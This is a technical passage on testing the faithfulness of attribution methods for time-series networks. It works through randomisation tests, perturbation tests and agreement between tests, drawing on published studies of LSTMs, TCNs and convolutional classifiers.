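The linear recurrence from the randomisation tests becomes a complete one-unit network with an input weight $w$ and an output weight $v$. Its hidden state is $h_t = a h_{t-1} + w x_t$, which starts at 0, and its output after the last step is $v h_T$. Substituting each state into the next gives

$$v h_T = v w \sum_{t=1}^{T} a^{T-t} x_t, \qquad \frac{\partial (v h_T)}{\partial x_t} = v w\, a^{T-t}.$$

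With $a = 0.9$ and $T = 50$, the gradient at the first step is 0.6 per cent of the gradient at the last. These gradients describe the network exactly, because early measurements do have little effect on its output.

As in the earlier example, the exact gradient fails a randomisation test that ranks absolute scores, because any two such networks with $a$ between 0 and 1 rank the time points identically. Keeping the signs doesn't fix the test, because the correlation is then 1 if $vw$ has the same sign in both networks and -1 otherwise. If random weights produce each sign half the time, the correlations average 0, which looks like a perfect pass.

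*What about the Latent Space?* (2023) compares explanations across several architectures and recommends measuring their similarity with only the structural part of the SSIM, because the other parts suit images better. The structural part is essentially the correlation between the two maps within each window. But in any window of five points, the gradient maps for $a = 0.9$ and $a = 0.5$ have a correlation of 0.95, so the exact gradient would fail again. Real networks have many hidden units whose memory decays at different rates, so their maps will differ more than these, but the maps can still share a rise towards the end that is unrelated to what either network learned.

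The same rise can make a perturbation test too easy. Suppose $a = 0.9$ and all 50 inputs are equal. Setting the last ten to zero removes 65 per cent of the output, while setting ten random points to zero removes 20 per cent on average. As with the weather forecasts, someone who knows nothing about the network can rank the latest points first, so "latest first" is a more useful control here than a random order.

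Perturbing one step also alters every later hidden state. If $x_s$ changes by $\delta$, then $h_t$ changes by $w a^{t-s}\delta$ at every later time $t$. In this linear network, the effects of perturbing different steps add up. In an LSTM, the gates depend on the hidden state, so perturbing one step may change how the network processes later, unperturbed measurements. Suppose an LSTM ignores its input until an alarm at step 10 and then adds up the next 40 readings. Overwriting the alarm removes the contribution of all 40 readings, so overwriting the readings afterwards changes nothing. Any explanation that ranks the alarm first therefore gets the same most-relevant-first curve, however badly it ranks the other steps.

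### Vanishing saliency in LSTMs

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) asked whether the gates of an LSTM prevent this fading. They found that once the terms involving the recurrent weights have died away, each step back in time multiplies the gradient by roughly $G^o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t)\,G^f_t$, where $G^o_t$ is the output gate and $G^f_t$ is the forget gate. They concluded that the forget gate controls how much of the gradient survives. Along the cell state itself, the first two factors apply only once, at the final step, and the forget gates alone set the rate of decay. A gate of 0.99 preserves 37 per cent of the gradient over 99 steps, while a gate of 0.9 preserves almost nothing. Whether the gradient fades therefore depends on what the LSTM has learned.

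To test this, they generated noise with 100 channels and 100 time steps and added 1 to a block of values in one class, or subtracted 1 in the other. The block came early, in the middle or late. They compared each gradient map $R$ with the absolute values of the series using

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}.$$

The table gives this overlap, followed by the network's accuracy in per cent.

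| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 / 53.4 | 0.000 / 98.6 | 0.019 / 100.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.000 / 50.7 | 0.000 / 53.2 | 0.013 / 100.0 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 0.002 / 99.9 | 0.001 / 100.0 | 0.002 / 100.0 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 / 100.0 | 0.124 / 100.0 | 0.110 / 100.0 |

The two zeros for the plain LSTM mean different things. With the early block, the network was barely better than guessing, so it had not learned to use the block and a faithful map should not mark it. With the middle block, the network was right 98.6 per cent of the time. It must have used the block, because nothing else distinguished the classes, so the map should have marked it.

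Even a map that marks the block perfectly cannot reach an overlap of 1, because the series contains noise outside the block. The overlap also depends on the size of the scores, so a well-placed map with tiny values would get a result close to 0. This dependence may explain the results with max pooling, which gives every hidden state a direct route to the output. The classifier was almost always right, and gradients can be tiny when a network is very confident.

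Input-cell attention, the proposed remedy, gives the LSTM a weighted mixture of all measurements so far at every step, instead of only the current one. This connects the last step directly to the first measurement, so the gradient no longer has to pass through every state in between. The improvement in the table comes from training a different network, and that network's map would not explain the decisions of a plain LSTM already in use.

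Ismail and colleagues also used brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Networks trained on the rest period alone could not identify the preceding task, so the rest period could serve as a negative control. More than 70 per cent of the points in the top tenth of the plain LSTM's map fell in that period. Removing the top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2 per cent, whereas removing the points marked by the map of the network with input-cell attention lowered it by 6 per cent. Another network's explanation was therefore better than the LSTM's own gradient for finding points that the LSTM relied on. However, changes in the last few steps may still have affected the output most, in which case the gradient was accurate as a measure of sensitivity.

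### A benchmark across architectures

In the group's next study, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested more attribution methods and architectures. They compared an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a TCN and a Transformer, which is built on attention. They created 70 synthetic datasets by combining ten arrangements of the informative values with seven kinds of background, from independent noise to autoregressive series. Most of the reported results cover only networks with accuracy above 95 per cent, which avoids the problem with the early block.

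They changed the perturbation test in two ways. They removed the points that held a given share of the total attribution, instead of a fixed number of points, and they drew replacements from the process that had generated the background. With independent noise, these replacements leave no visible edge, but in an autoregressive series, where each value depends on the one before, a new value may still break the continuity.

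They also measured precision and recall against the known location of the signal, weighting each point by its score. Precision is the share of the marked points' total score that falls on informative points. Recall is the share of the informative points' total score that belongs to marked points. The weighting makes recall lenient. An attribution that puts its entire score on one of 100 informative points has a recall of 1, because the 99 points it missed add nothing to the total.

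Architecture affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did. For the LSTM, removing the points ranked highest by any method did not lower accuracy clearly more than removing points in a random order. For the TCN, the gradient and SmoothGrad produced the steepest falls in accuracy on every dataset. But a steep fall did not mean that the map was correct, and the methods with the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision and recall. The table shows results for the TCN on two datasets, one where the informative block has a fixed position and one where it moves between series.

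| Attribution | Fixed block, precision-recall area (higher is better) | Fixed block, accuracy area (lower is better) | Moving block, precision-recall area | Moving block, accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
| Gradient with temporal saliency rescaling | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

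For the fixed block, the perturbation test ranks the three standard methods in the reverse order of the known answer. A method with a steep fall could have low recall simply because the network uses only part of the block. Low precision is stronger evidence of a fault in the method because it means that the map marks noise.

The maps usually highlighted the right time steps but marked almost every channel at those steps. One reason may be that the first layer mixes all channels at each step. In a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, the gradient for channel $i$ at time $t$ is $w_i\delta_t$, where $w_i$ is the channel's input weight and $\delta_t$ is the gradient reaching that unit at time $t$. The ratio between two channels' scores is therefore constant over time, so the map can't mark only temperature at step 10 and only pressure at step 20. The ratio can vary in networks with more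 units, and Ismail and colleagues consider the exact mechanism an open question.

Two convolutional designs also gave different maps. The maps separated informative channels from uninformative ones when the network treated channels and time steps as the two dimensions of an image, but not when the network was a TCN. When the researchers reshaped images of handwritten digits into a single long channel, the TCN's maps became easy to interpret. Good results with one channel may therefore not extend to several, even for the same kind of network.

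Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, sets all channels at one time step to zero and measures how much the whole attribution map changes. For the steps that cause a large change, it repeats this with each channel separately and multiplies the two results. With 50 steps and 50 channels, this requires 300 maps if only the top tenth of steps go on to the second stage, and 2,550 if all do.

Rescaling improved all four of the gradient's figures in the table, but it can ruin a correct explanation. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input, so setting a value to zero doesn't change the map and every rescaled score is 0. Input times gradient avoids this problem, because zeroing a value removes its contribution from the map.

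### Edges, borders and pooling in convolutional networks

A convolutional network can respond to a perturbation as if it were a pattern in the data. A filter with the values (1, -1) that slides along the flat series (3, 3, 3, 3) subtracts each value from the one before and gives 0, 0, 0. Setting the second point to zero changes the series to (3, 0, 3, 3), and the filter gives 3, -3, 0. The perturbation has removed one reading, but it has also created a sharp fall and a sharp rise.

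The number of new edges depends on how the overwritten points are arranged. Ten neighbouring zeros in a long flat series create one fall and one rise, while ten isolated zeros create ten of each. This is one reason scattered attributions can disrupt a series more than compact ones, even if the flat stretch contains no evidence.

Pooling determines how much these edges affect the output. A rectified linear unit keeps only the response of 3. In a series of 100 points, global average pooling averages that response over 99 filter positions, so the first isolated zero raises the pooled value from 0 to 0.03. With global max pooling, the same zero raises it from 0 to 3 and further zeros don't change it, so the curve has one abrupt step at the start, whichever interior point the researcher overwrites first.

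Points at the ends behave differently because many networks pad the series with zeros. With a zero added on each side of (3, 3, 3, 3), the filter gives -3, 0, 0, 0, 3. Setting the first point to zero gives 0, -3, 0, 0, 3. This only moves the existing edge by one place, so the result of either kind of pooling stays the same. Setting a middle point to zero creates a new pair of edges, so a test that replaces points with zeros can make the middle of a recording look more important than the ends.

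The receptive field also limits how far the effect of changing one point can spread. In an FCN with a receptive field of 14 points, the change affects at most 14 positions in the last convolutional layer, however long the series is. In a recurrent network, changing the first point can affect every hidden state. InceptionTime has a receptive field of up to 235 points, so changing the first point of a short series can likewise affect every position in its last convolutional layer.

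Ismail Fawaz and colleagues give the class activation map for class $c$ as $\sum_m w_m^c A_m(t)$, where $A_m(t)$ is the output of the last layer's filter $m$ at time $t$ and $w_m^c$ is its weight for the class. With global average pooling, the class score is the average of this map over time, apart from a constant, so the map shows exactly how much each position in the last layer contributes to the score. But each of those positions in an FCN depends on 14 input points, so overwriting only the point at the map's peak may miss the measurement that caused the peak.

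A receptive field can also cause a false fail in a randomisation test. Suppose a TCN classifies a series of 200 points from its last position, where its receptive field covers only the latest 64. The other 136 points have a gradient of exactly zero, whatever the weights. The maps from before and after randomisation share these zeros, which inflate the rank correlation of absolute scores, as the black pixels did for Integrated Gradients. Researchers should therefore leave those points out before comparing the maps.

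### Frequency and phase

Sometimes a network relies on a property that isn't located at any one moment. A faulty bearing, for example, may vibrate at the wrong frequency throughout the recording. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi call such properties latent features and report in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* that attribution methods systematically fail to show them. The extended study, *What about the Latent Space?*, simulated series as sums of sine waves. The label depended either on a short pattern at some position or on the frequency, amplitude or phase (shift in time) of a wave.

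The study applied Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP to several networks and found that the maps were not interpretable when the label depended on a latent feature. The conclusions this result supports depend on the networks' accuracy.

| Network | Short pattern | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85.4 | 97.5 | 51.6 | 99.8 |
| CNN | 62.2 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
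| TCN | 74.4 | 96.1 | 98.4 | 99.8 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 93.1 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 100.0 |

The plain LSTM did little better than guessing on phase, so we can't use its map for that task to judge whether attribution methods can show phase. The same applies in part to the CNN on short patterns. The frequency and amplitude results are more informative because every network learned those tasks well.

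Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a convolutional network by hand, so they knew how it separated waves of around 1 Hz from waves of around 4 Hz. One filter passes slow waves, another passes fast ones, and average pooling measures the strength of each. Integrated Gradients over time marked points at regular intervals, which revealed little about how the network worked. When they rewrote the series as a sum of frequencies and applied Integrated Gradients to the frequencies, the map marked 1 Hz for the first class and 4 Hz for the second. Both maps add up to the same change in output, so completeness can't be used to choose between them.

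A perturbation test over time would work poorly on this network. Overwriting one point of a 1 Hz wave amounts to adding a spike, which contains every frequency equally, so the fast filter's output would rise from almost zero. Overwriting a longer stretch runs into the same redundancy as with repeated heartbeats, because any sufficiently long stretch of the steady wave that remains still reveals its frequency.

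Removing a frequency instead of a time point would give a clearer result. Removing the 1 Hz component would eliminate the slow filter's response, while removing the 4 Hz component would change almost nothing. However, the researcher has to choose the right transformation before running the test. For a network that detects a short pattern, a frequency map would spread one brief event over many frequencies and be just as hard to interpret.

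### How far the evidence carries over

Results from one architecture are weak evidence about another. When zeros replaced the original values in the 2019 study of sensor data by Schlegel's group, DeepLIFT ranked first for the convolutional network and last for the LSTM. Šimić's group included LSTMs in its large comparison, but much of the detailed work on replacement values and class differences used only convolutional networks. Löffler and colleagues also used convolutional classifiers in their case study.

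Research on series with several channels has relied more on recurrent networks. *WinTSR* (2024) criticises earlier studies for using simple models such as LSTMs and gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, instead of the models now in use. Because the architecture tends to vary with the type of data, it is hard to separate their effects. If an LSTM's maps look worse on 50 channels than an FCN's do on one, the number of channels may be responsible.

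Applying one test to several architectures doesn't solve the problem if the test favours one of them. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) placed the same series at three positions in a larger block of noise and checked whether the series' points kept the same order of importance. On a power-demand dataset, Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 0.85 with an LSTM, 0.06 with a TCN and 0.03 with a Transformer.

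The LSTM's high score may be a false pass. Balestra and colleagues observed that the latest time steps tended to get the highest importance scores. A map that always rises towards the end, like the gradient of the one-unit network, would rank the points identically at all three positions and score a perfect 1, even if it reflected nothing the network had learned from the series.

Recent work tests recurrent models directly. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses a bidirectional LSTM on human activity, electrical transformer load, electrocardiogram and share price data. The method computes Shapley values for groups of related channels over stretches of time. Kim and Park deleted the highest-ranked input values and measured how much the network's error increased. A larger increase is supposed to indicate a better explanation.

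| Method | Activity | Transformer load | Electrocardiograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.523 | 10.344 | 0.066 |
| TimeSHAP | 2.294 | 14.867 | 0.098 |
| SequenceSHAP | 3.453 | 22.208 | 0.132 |
| TSHAP | 3.089 | 24.411 | 0.087 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | 3.955 | 26.524 | 0.171 |

GroupSegment-SHAP also came first on share prices. Kim and Park report the same advantage on a Transformer and on Mamba, another recent sequence model, but they did not test a convolutional network. All the explainers and the main test replaced missing values with averages, which removes one source of unfairness between methods but not the circularity between explainer and test. When they used zeros or noise instead, their own method's score on electrical transformer load fell by only 4 to 5 per cent. They don't give these figures for the other methods, so the ranking might still change.

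The comparison has no random ranking and no "latest first" ranking. For a bidirectional LSTM, the right control depends on how the network produces its output. If it combines the final state of each direction, points near both ends have the shortest paths to the output and those in the middle have the longest. If it uses the states of both directions only at the last time step, the backward direction has processed just one measurement at that step, so the bias towards recent points remains. This second arrangement might explain why the bidirectional LSTM in the 2019 experiment did no better than guessing when the block came early.

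## Whether different tests agree with one another

Two tests that measure the same property should rank explanations the same way. If their rankings differ, either at least one test is wrong or the tests measure different things. Researchers can check for agreement even on real networks, where nobody knows which explanation is right. But agreement doesn't prove that the tests are accurate, because they can share a flaw, such as replacing inputs with a value that disrupts the network.

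### Reliability statistics from psychometrics

This concern first arose with images, when *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) used statistics from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. Psychometrics distinguishes reliability (giving consistent results) from validity (measuring the intended property). A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high is reliable but not valid. But a valid test must be reliable, so inconsistent results cast doubt on a test even when nobody knows the right answers.

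They measured three kinds of agreement:

- Agreement between inputs: does one test rank the attribution methods in the same order on every image?
- Agreement between attribution methods: do the scores that one test gives to different methods rise and fall together from image to image?
- Agreement between tests: do two tests give high scores to the same images' explanations when the attribution method stays the same?

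They measured the first kind with Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the test ranks the methods in the same order on every image, and 0 means the order is random. Suppose a test ranks method A above method B on 80 images out of 100. The rankings on two randomly chosen images then differ about 32 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, so $\alpha$ is about 0.36. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. To reach 0.65 in this example, the test would have to rank the methods in the same order on about 90 images.

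Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared gradient magnitude, input times gradient, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation) with an edge detector that ignores the network. As tests, they used the area over the perturbation curve in both orders, and the correlation between each pixel's score and the fall in output when only that pixel is replaced. The table gives $\alpha$ with the edge detector included.

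| Test | Average colour as replacement | Random colours as replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The highest $\alpha$ falls from 0.48 to 0.37 without the edge detector, which the test consistently ranked low. A low $\alpha$ may come from a flaw in the test, or one method may really describe the network better on some images and worse on others. In either case, the method with the best average over 10,000 images may not be the best one for the next image.

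Attribution methods agreed most on the most-relevant-first test, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.67 when the edge detector was left out. For the single-pixel correlation, the values were only 0.13 to 0.18. High values are ambiguous, because if the network's output drops sharply on some images whatever the researcher overwrites, every method will score well on those images. The test will then look reliable because it has measured how fragile the images are.

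The tests also disagreed with one another. When the average colour replaced the original pixels, input times gradient came first in most-relevant-first order and last in least-relevant-first order. Deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector did best in least-relevant-first order, which is a false pass for the edge detector because it does not use the network. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that edge-like maps do well because they give low scores to large blocks of uniform colour, which can be overwritten with little loss of information. They also found that the methods with negative relevance scores did worse than random in this order, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network's confidence was 0.8 or less. When confidence is already close to its maximum, removing evidence against the network's answer can hardly raise it.

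Across images, the single-pixel correlation had a rank correlation of 0.00 to 0.34 with the most-relevant-first score, depending on the attribution method. Even two versions of the most-relevant-first test that differed only in how they replaced pixels had a correlation of just 0.57 to 0.77. The correlation between most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first scores reached 0.77 for DeepSHAP, but this may indicate disagreement, because a lower score is better in least-relevant-first order. If Tomsett and colleagues correlated the raw scores, DeepSHAP tended to do badly in one order on the images where it did well in the other. Fragile images, on which the model's output drops easily whichever pixels are replaced, would also produce this pattern.

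These results all come from a single network and dataset. Tomsett and colleagues present them as an example of how such tests can be unreliable, and advise researchers to repeat the checks on their own models.

### Six measures on time series

Löffler and colleagues ran a broader comparison for time series, with nine attribution methods and 729 experiments. For classification, they trained an FCN and a TCN on six datasets. For segmentation, which assigns a class to every time step, they trained a bidirectional LSTM and U-Time, a convolutional network, on recordings from an electric screwdriver.

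Besides running randomisation and perturbation tests, they measured four properties. Class sensitivity is high if the maps for the most and least likely classes differ. Robustness is high if small changes to the input barely change the map. Stability is high if series of the same class get similar maps, after allowing for shifts in time. Localisation, which they used only for segmentation, compares the map with the segments people labelled.

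The table summarises their account of the classification results. A blank means that they did not single out the method on that measure.

| Method | Change under randomisation | Point-wise perturbation | Class sensitivity | Robustness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | High | | | Low | |
| Integrated Gradients | High | Below average | Low | | High |
| SmoothGrad | | | | Low | Low |
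| Guided Backpropagation | Low | | Low | | |
| Grad-CAM | | Above average | Highest | High | |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Low | Above average | | High | High |
| Relevance propagation | Low | | | High | |
| LIME | High | | | Low | Low |
| KernelSHAP | High | | | High | Low |

No method did well on every test. Integrated Gradients' explanations changed, as they should, when the model's weights were randomised, but the method did worse than average when the researchers overwrote the points it ranked highest. Löffler and colleagues suspect the cause is its baseline, which was a series of zeros, whereas their test replaced points with the dataset's average value at each time. The two results are compatible, because dependence on the model's weights is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Guided Grad-CAM's results are harder to reconcile. It failed the randomisation test, yet it did better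 than most methods at finding important points in the perturbation test, which it should not do if its maps are insensitive to what the network learned. One of the two tests must therefore have misjudged it.

Löffler and colleagues computed the correlation between every pair of measures, concluded that all six are independent of one another, and therefore recommend using all of them. But in the table, three of the four methods whose maps changed most under randomisation had low robustness or low stability, so these measures may be connected. Noise could explain this, because it improves a method's score on the randomisation test and worsens its scores on the other two measures. LIME and KernelSHAP also rely on random samples, so their maps can change even when the network does not.

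A correlation can also be low because it pools scores from several datasets. Suppose one test gives two methods scores of 0.3 and 0.5 on the first dataset and 0.5 and 0.7 on the second. Another test gives them 0.5 and 0.7 on the first and 0.3 and 0.5 on the second. Both tests rank the methods in the same order on both datasets, but the correlation over all four pairs of scores is 0. Pooling could have had this effect here, because the choice of dataset affected the scores strongly, much more than the choice between FCN and TCN. Correlations within each dataset would show whether pooling lowered the overall correlation.

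### Points, stretches and regularisation

Two tests can disagree even when both overwrite the input and record the model's output. The point-wise test of Löffler and colleagues overwrites the values with the highest importance scores one after another, up to a fifth of the input. Their subsequence test overwrites a continuous stretch around the point with the highest importance score. Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM did best on the point-wise test but comparatively poorly on the subsequence test. Results were generally better on the point-wise test, and Löffler and colleagues inferred that the explanation methods identify individual points well but miss longer patterns.

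That inference is shaky, because the two scores have different formulas and the result also depends on where the network's evidence lies in the series. Suppose one network adds up four equal readings scattered along a series, another adds up four neighbouring ones, and each network's explanation correctly marks the four readings it uses. Overwriting the marked points removes the entire output of both networks. Overwriting a stretch of five points centred on one of them removes a quarter of the first network's output but at least three-quarters of the second's. Löffler and colleagues themselves question whether evidence is clustered in many kinds of time series, and recommend the point-wise test when in doubt.

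How the network was trained also affected the two tests differently. Löffler and colleagues retrained the FCN on three datasets with different kinds of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout switches off random units during training, so the network learns to rely on many features. Weight penalties push the weights towards zero, and one kind, $\ell_1$, favours using only a few features. A little dropout gave better point-wise scores than either weight penalty on all three datasets, while the $\ell_1$ penalty improved the subsequence scores on all three. On the FordA engine recordings, these networks differed in accuracy by no more than about 1 per cent.

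Equal accuracy therefore does not guarantee equal faithfulness scores. But the scores may have changed only because the networks relied on different features.

The results provide little evidence about recurrent networks. Löffler and colleagues left plain LSTMs out of the classification study because the maps for these models were noisy or vanished in preliminary experiments. In the segmentation study, the bidirectional LSTM was slightly more accurate than U-Time (85 per cent against 83), but no attribution method worked reliably on it.

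On U-Time, Grad-CAM's maps matched the labelled segments almost perfectly, but the localisation score may have favoured Grad-CAM because its maps are broad and smooth. The score is the share of each labelled segment where the network predicts the right class and the attribution exceeds a cut-off. A map with the same positive value everywhere would always exceed the cut-off and get the highest score that the network's accuracy allows.

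### Similar maps with very different scores

A second comparison on convolutional classifiers gives rare evidence of how much of the disagreement is noise. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) applied 12 attribution methods to a one-dimensional version of AlexNet, an early image network, using 100 test series from each of six datasets. In one test, they started from a series of zeros, restored the original points in order of importance, and recorded how much of the data they needed to recover 90 per cent of the network's predictions. They also measured infidelity, which is the average squared gap between the change in output predicted from the attribution scores and the actual change when the input is perturbed. Finally, they used one series per dataset to measure sensitivity, which is how much the attribution map changes when the input changes slightly.

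The table shows some of the results for FordA. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Data needed | Infidelity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 1.354 | 0.091 |
| Gradient | 88% | 1.364 | 0.076 |
| Occlusion | 43% | 1.375 | 0.025 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 33% | 1.378 | 0.040 |
| KernelSHAP | 90% | 1.379 | 0.888 |
| Feature ablation | 44% | 1.387 | 0.046 |

Of the 12 methods, the gradient had the second-best infidelity but needed nearly the most data in the restoration test. Feature ablation had the second-worst infidelity but needed relatively little data. One reason the tests disagree is that infidelity depends on the size of the scores, while the restoration test uses only their order. If a model's output is $3a + b$, scores of 30 for $a$ and 10 for $b$ put the inputs in the right order but predict changes ten times too large. Scores of 1.9 and 2.1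 put them in the wrong order but have a far better infidelity.

Another reason is that the infidelity measurements are imprecise. Feature ablation and a related method, feature permutation, scored identically on data needed, sensitivity and smoothness for all six datasets, so they presumably produced the same or nearly the same maps. Yet on the ECG5000 heartbeats, feature permutation had the second-best infidelity (0.795) and feature ablation the worst (0.846), a gap that covers about nine-tenths of the range of all 12 methods. Mercier and colleagues used 100 random perturbations for each method, which was apparently too few to rank the methods on that dataset.

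The randomisation results also conflict with those from the other tests. Guided Backpropagation needed the least data on FordA, but on a dataset of handwriting movements its maps stayed close to the originals when only the upper layers were random, and changed sharply when the lower layers were random. KernelSHAP was among the three methods whose maps changed most when the network learned shuffled labels, which counts in its favour on that test. But its maps also changed greatly under slight changes to the input, so noise could explain that result. Mercier and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the use, which assumes that the tests measure the properties they are named after.

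### Measurement error or several properties

The tests may disagree because faithfulness is one property and they measure it badly. If so, better measurement should make them agree more. Alternatively, faithfulness may cover several properties, and tests of different properties would disagree even if all of them were exact.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, defend the second reading. They write a test's score for an explanation $e$ as

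$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right]$$

The formula has three components. The comparisons are altered inputs, drawn from $\nu$, that the researcher runs the model on. The assessment $\ell$ determines which model response counts in the explanation's favour, such as a large fall in output. The aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve, for example, differ only in their comparisons.

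They also proved that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four inputs and an output of 20. Removing only input 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Because the inputs interact, removing two together doesn't lower the output by the sum of their individual effects. The output falls to 6 without inputs 1 and 2, to 5 without 2 and 3, and to 1 without 3 and 4. The table compares three explanations, with comprehensiveness and sufficiency calculated for the two highest-scoring inputs.

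| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores better on one of the two tests. The scores are exact, so more data or better measurement would not remove the disagreement. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, not that they are common. It also depends on interactions between inputs. If the output were a sum of separate contributions from each input, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would always add up to the same total, and the two tests could never disagree. A conflict between them may therefore be better evidence about the network than about the explanation.

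Shanklin and colleagues trace the problem to the explanations, because a list of scores can be read as a prediction of how the output changes when each input changes, as a ranking, or as a way to select a few important inputs. They argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine which reading applies. Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

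A test that corrects one factor at a time would better serve an applicant looking for errors. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can fail. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would get any credit. An explanation's purpose can therefore narrow the choice of test without settling it. Their analysis also leaves out tests that change the model, such as ROAR, so it does not explain why randomisation and perturbation tests conflict.

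Neither reading explains every disagreement. The tests of the four-input model disagree without any error, while the ECG5000 results seem to differ only because of error, since the researchers measured the same thing. Most published disagreements could have either cause. If two tests measure the same property with independent random errors, the correlation between their scores is $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their reliabilities, the share of each score's variance that is not noise. With reliabilities of 0.4, two tests of the same property would correlate at only 0.4. The low correlations that Löffler and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence of separate properties until someone repeats each test and measures its noise. Tomsett and colleagues did not repeat their tests in this way because their attribution methods and network were deterministic, although one of their replacements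 used random colours.

### Reporting several tests when none has been validated

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises researchers to evaluate each method with several different tests and report where the tests disagree, and two of the ten items in its reporting checklist cover such tests. When two attribution methods disagree, it recommends checking that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, comparing their baselines and their treatment of missing features, and estimating the error in each. It treats the disagreement as substantive only if it remains after these checks. The same checks would suit disagreements between two perturbation tests, which often differ in replacement value, region length and stopping point at once.

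Reporting every result makes an unfavourable one harder to hide, but it also gives each method more chances to come first on at least one test. If six unrelated tests each ranked nine methods at random, any given method would have a 51 per cent chance of doing so. Choosing the test for a stated purpose before seeing the results would guard against this better than adding tests.

The value of requiring an explanation to pass several tests depends on error rates that nobody has measured. Suppose each of three tests passes half of all unfaithful explanations and 80 per cent of faithful ones. If their errors are independent, 12.5 per cent of unfaithful explanations and 51 per cent of faithful ones pass all three. If all three tests pass the same unfaithful explanations, half of all unfaithful explanations still pass, and the second and third tests catch none that the first missed. Low correlations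 between scores do not show whether the tests make the same mistakes.

Löffler and colleagues recommend applying the tests in sequence. They first discard methods that do badly on randomisation or perturbation, then check the rest for class sensitivity and robustness. For a TCN trained on FordB, the first step removed Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and KernelSHAP, and the second removed Integrated Gradients, which left the gradient and LIME. But random maps also scored high on randomisation and got a relatively high 0.57 on point-wise perturbation. Löffler and colleagues treat this as a warning about the faithfulness scores and leave the explanation to future work. Until these results are explained, agreement between the randomisation and perturbation tests is weak support for any method that does not clearly beat the random maps on both.

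## Whether the tests agree with known answers

Several tests can agree with one another and all be wrong, so researchers also try them on cases where they already know the right answer. They usually plant a feature, such as a burst of waves, at a recorded place in synthetic noise and train a network to classify the series by it. A perturbation test agrees with the known answer if it gives its best scores to the attributions that find the feature. A more direct approach is to build a model with known weights, so that researchers don't have to infer from the data what it relies on.

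### Scoring an explanation against a planted feature

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, treat the comparison as a search problem. The program that generates a series also records a mask, which is 1 at every time point of the feature and 0 elsewhere. The researcher marks each point whose attribution is at least $t$ and computes

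$$\text{Precision}(t) = \frac{TP(t)}{TP(t)+FP(t)}, \qquad \text{Recall}(t) = \frac{TP(t)}{P}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of marked points inside the feature, $FP$ is the number of marked points outside it, and $P$ is the length of the feature. Suppose a feature covers points 2 and 3 of a five-point series, and an attribution ranks the points in the order 2, 5, 3, 1, 4. Marking one point gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Marking two lowers the precision to 0.5, and marking three gives a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1.

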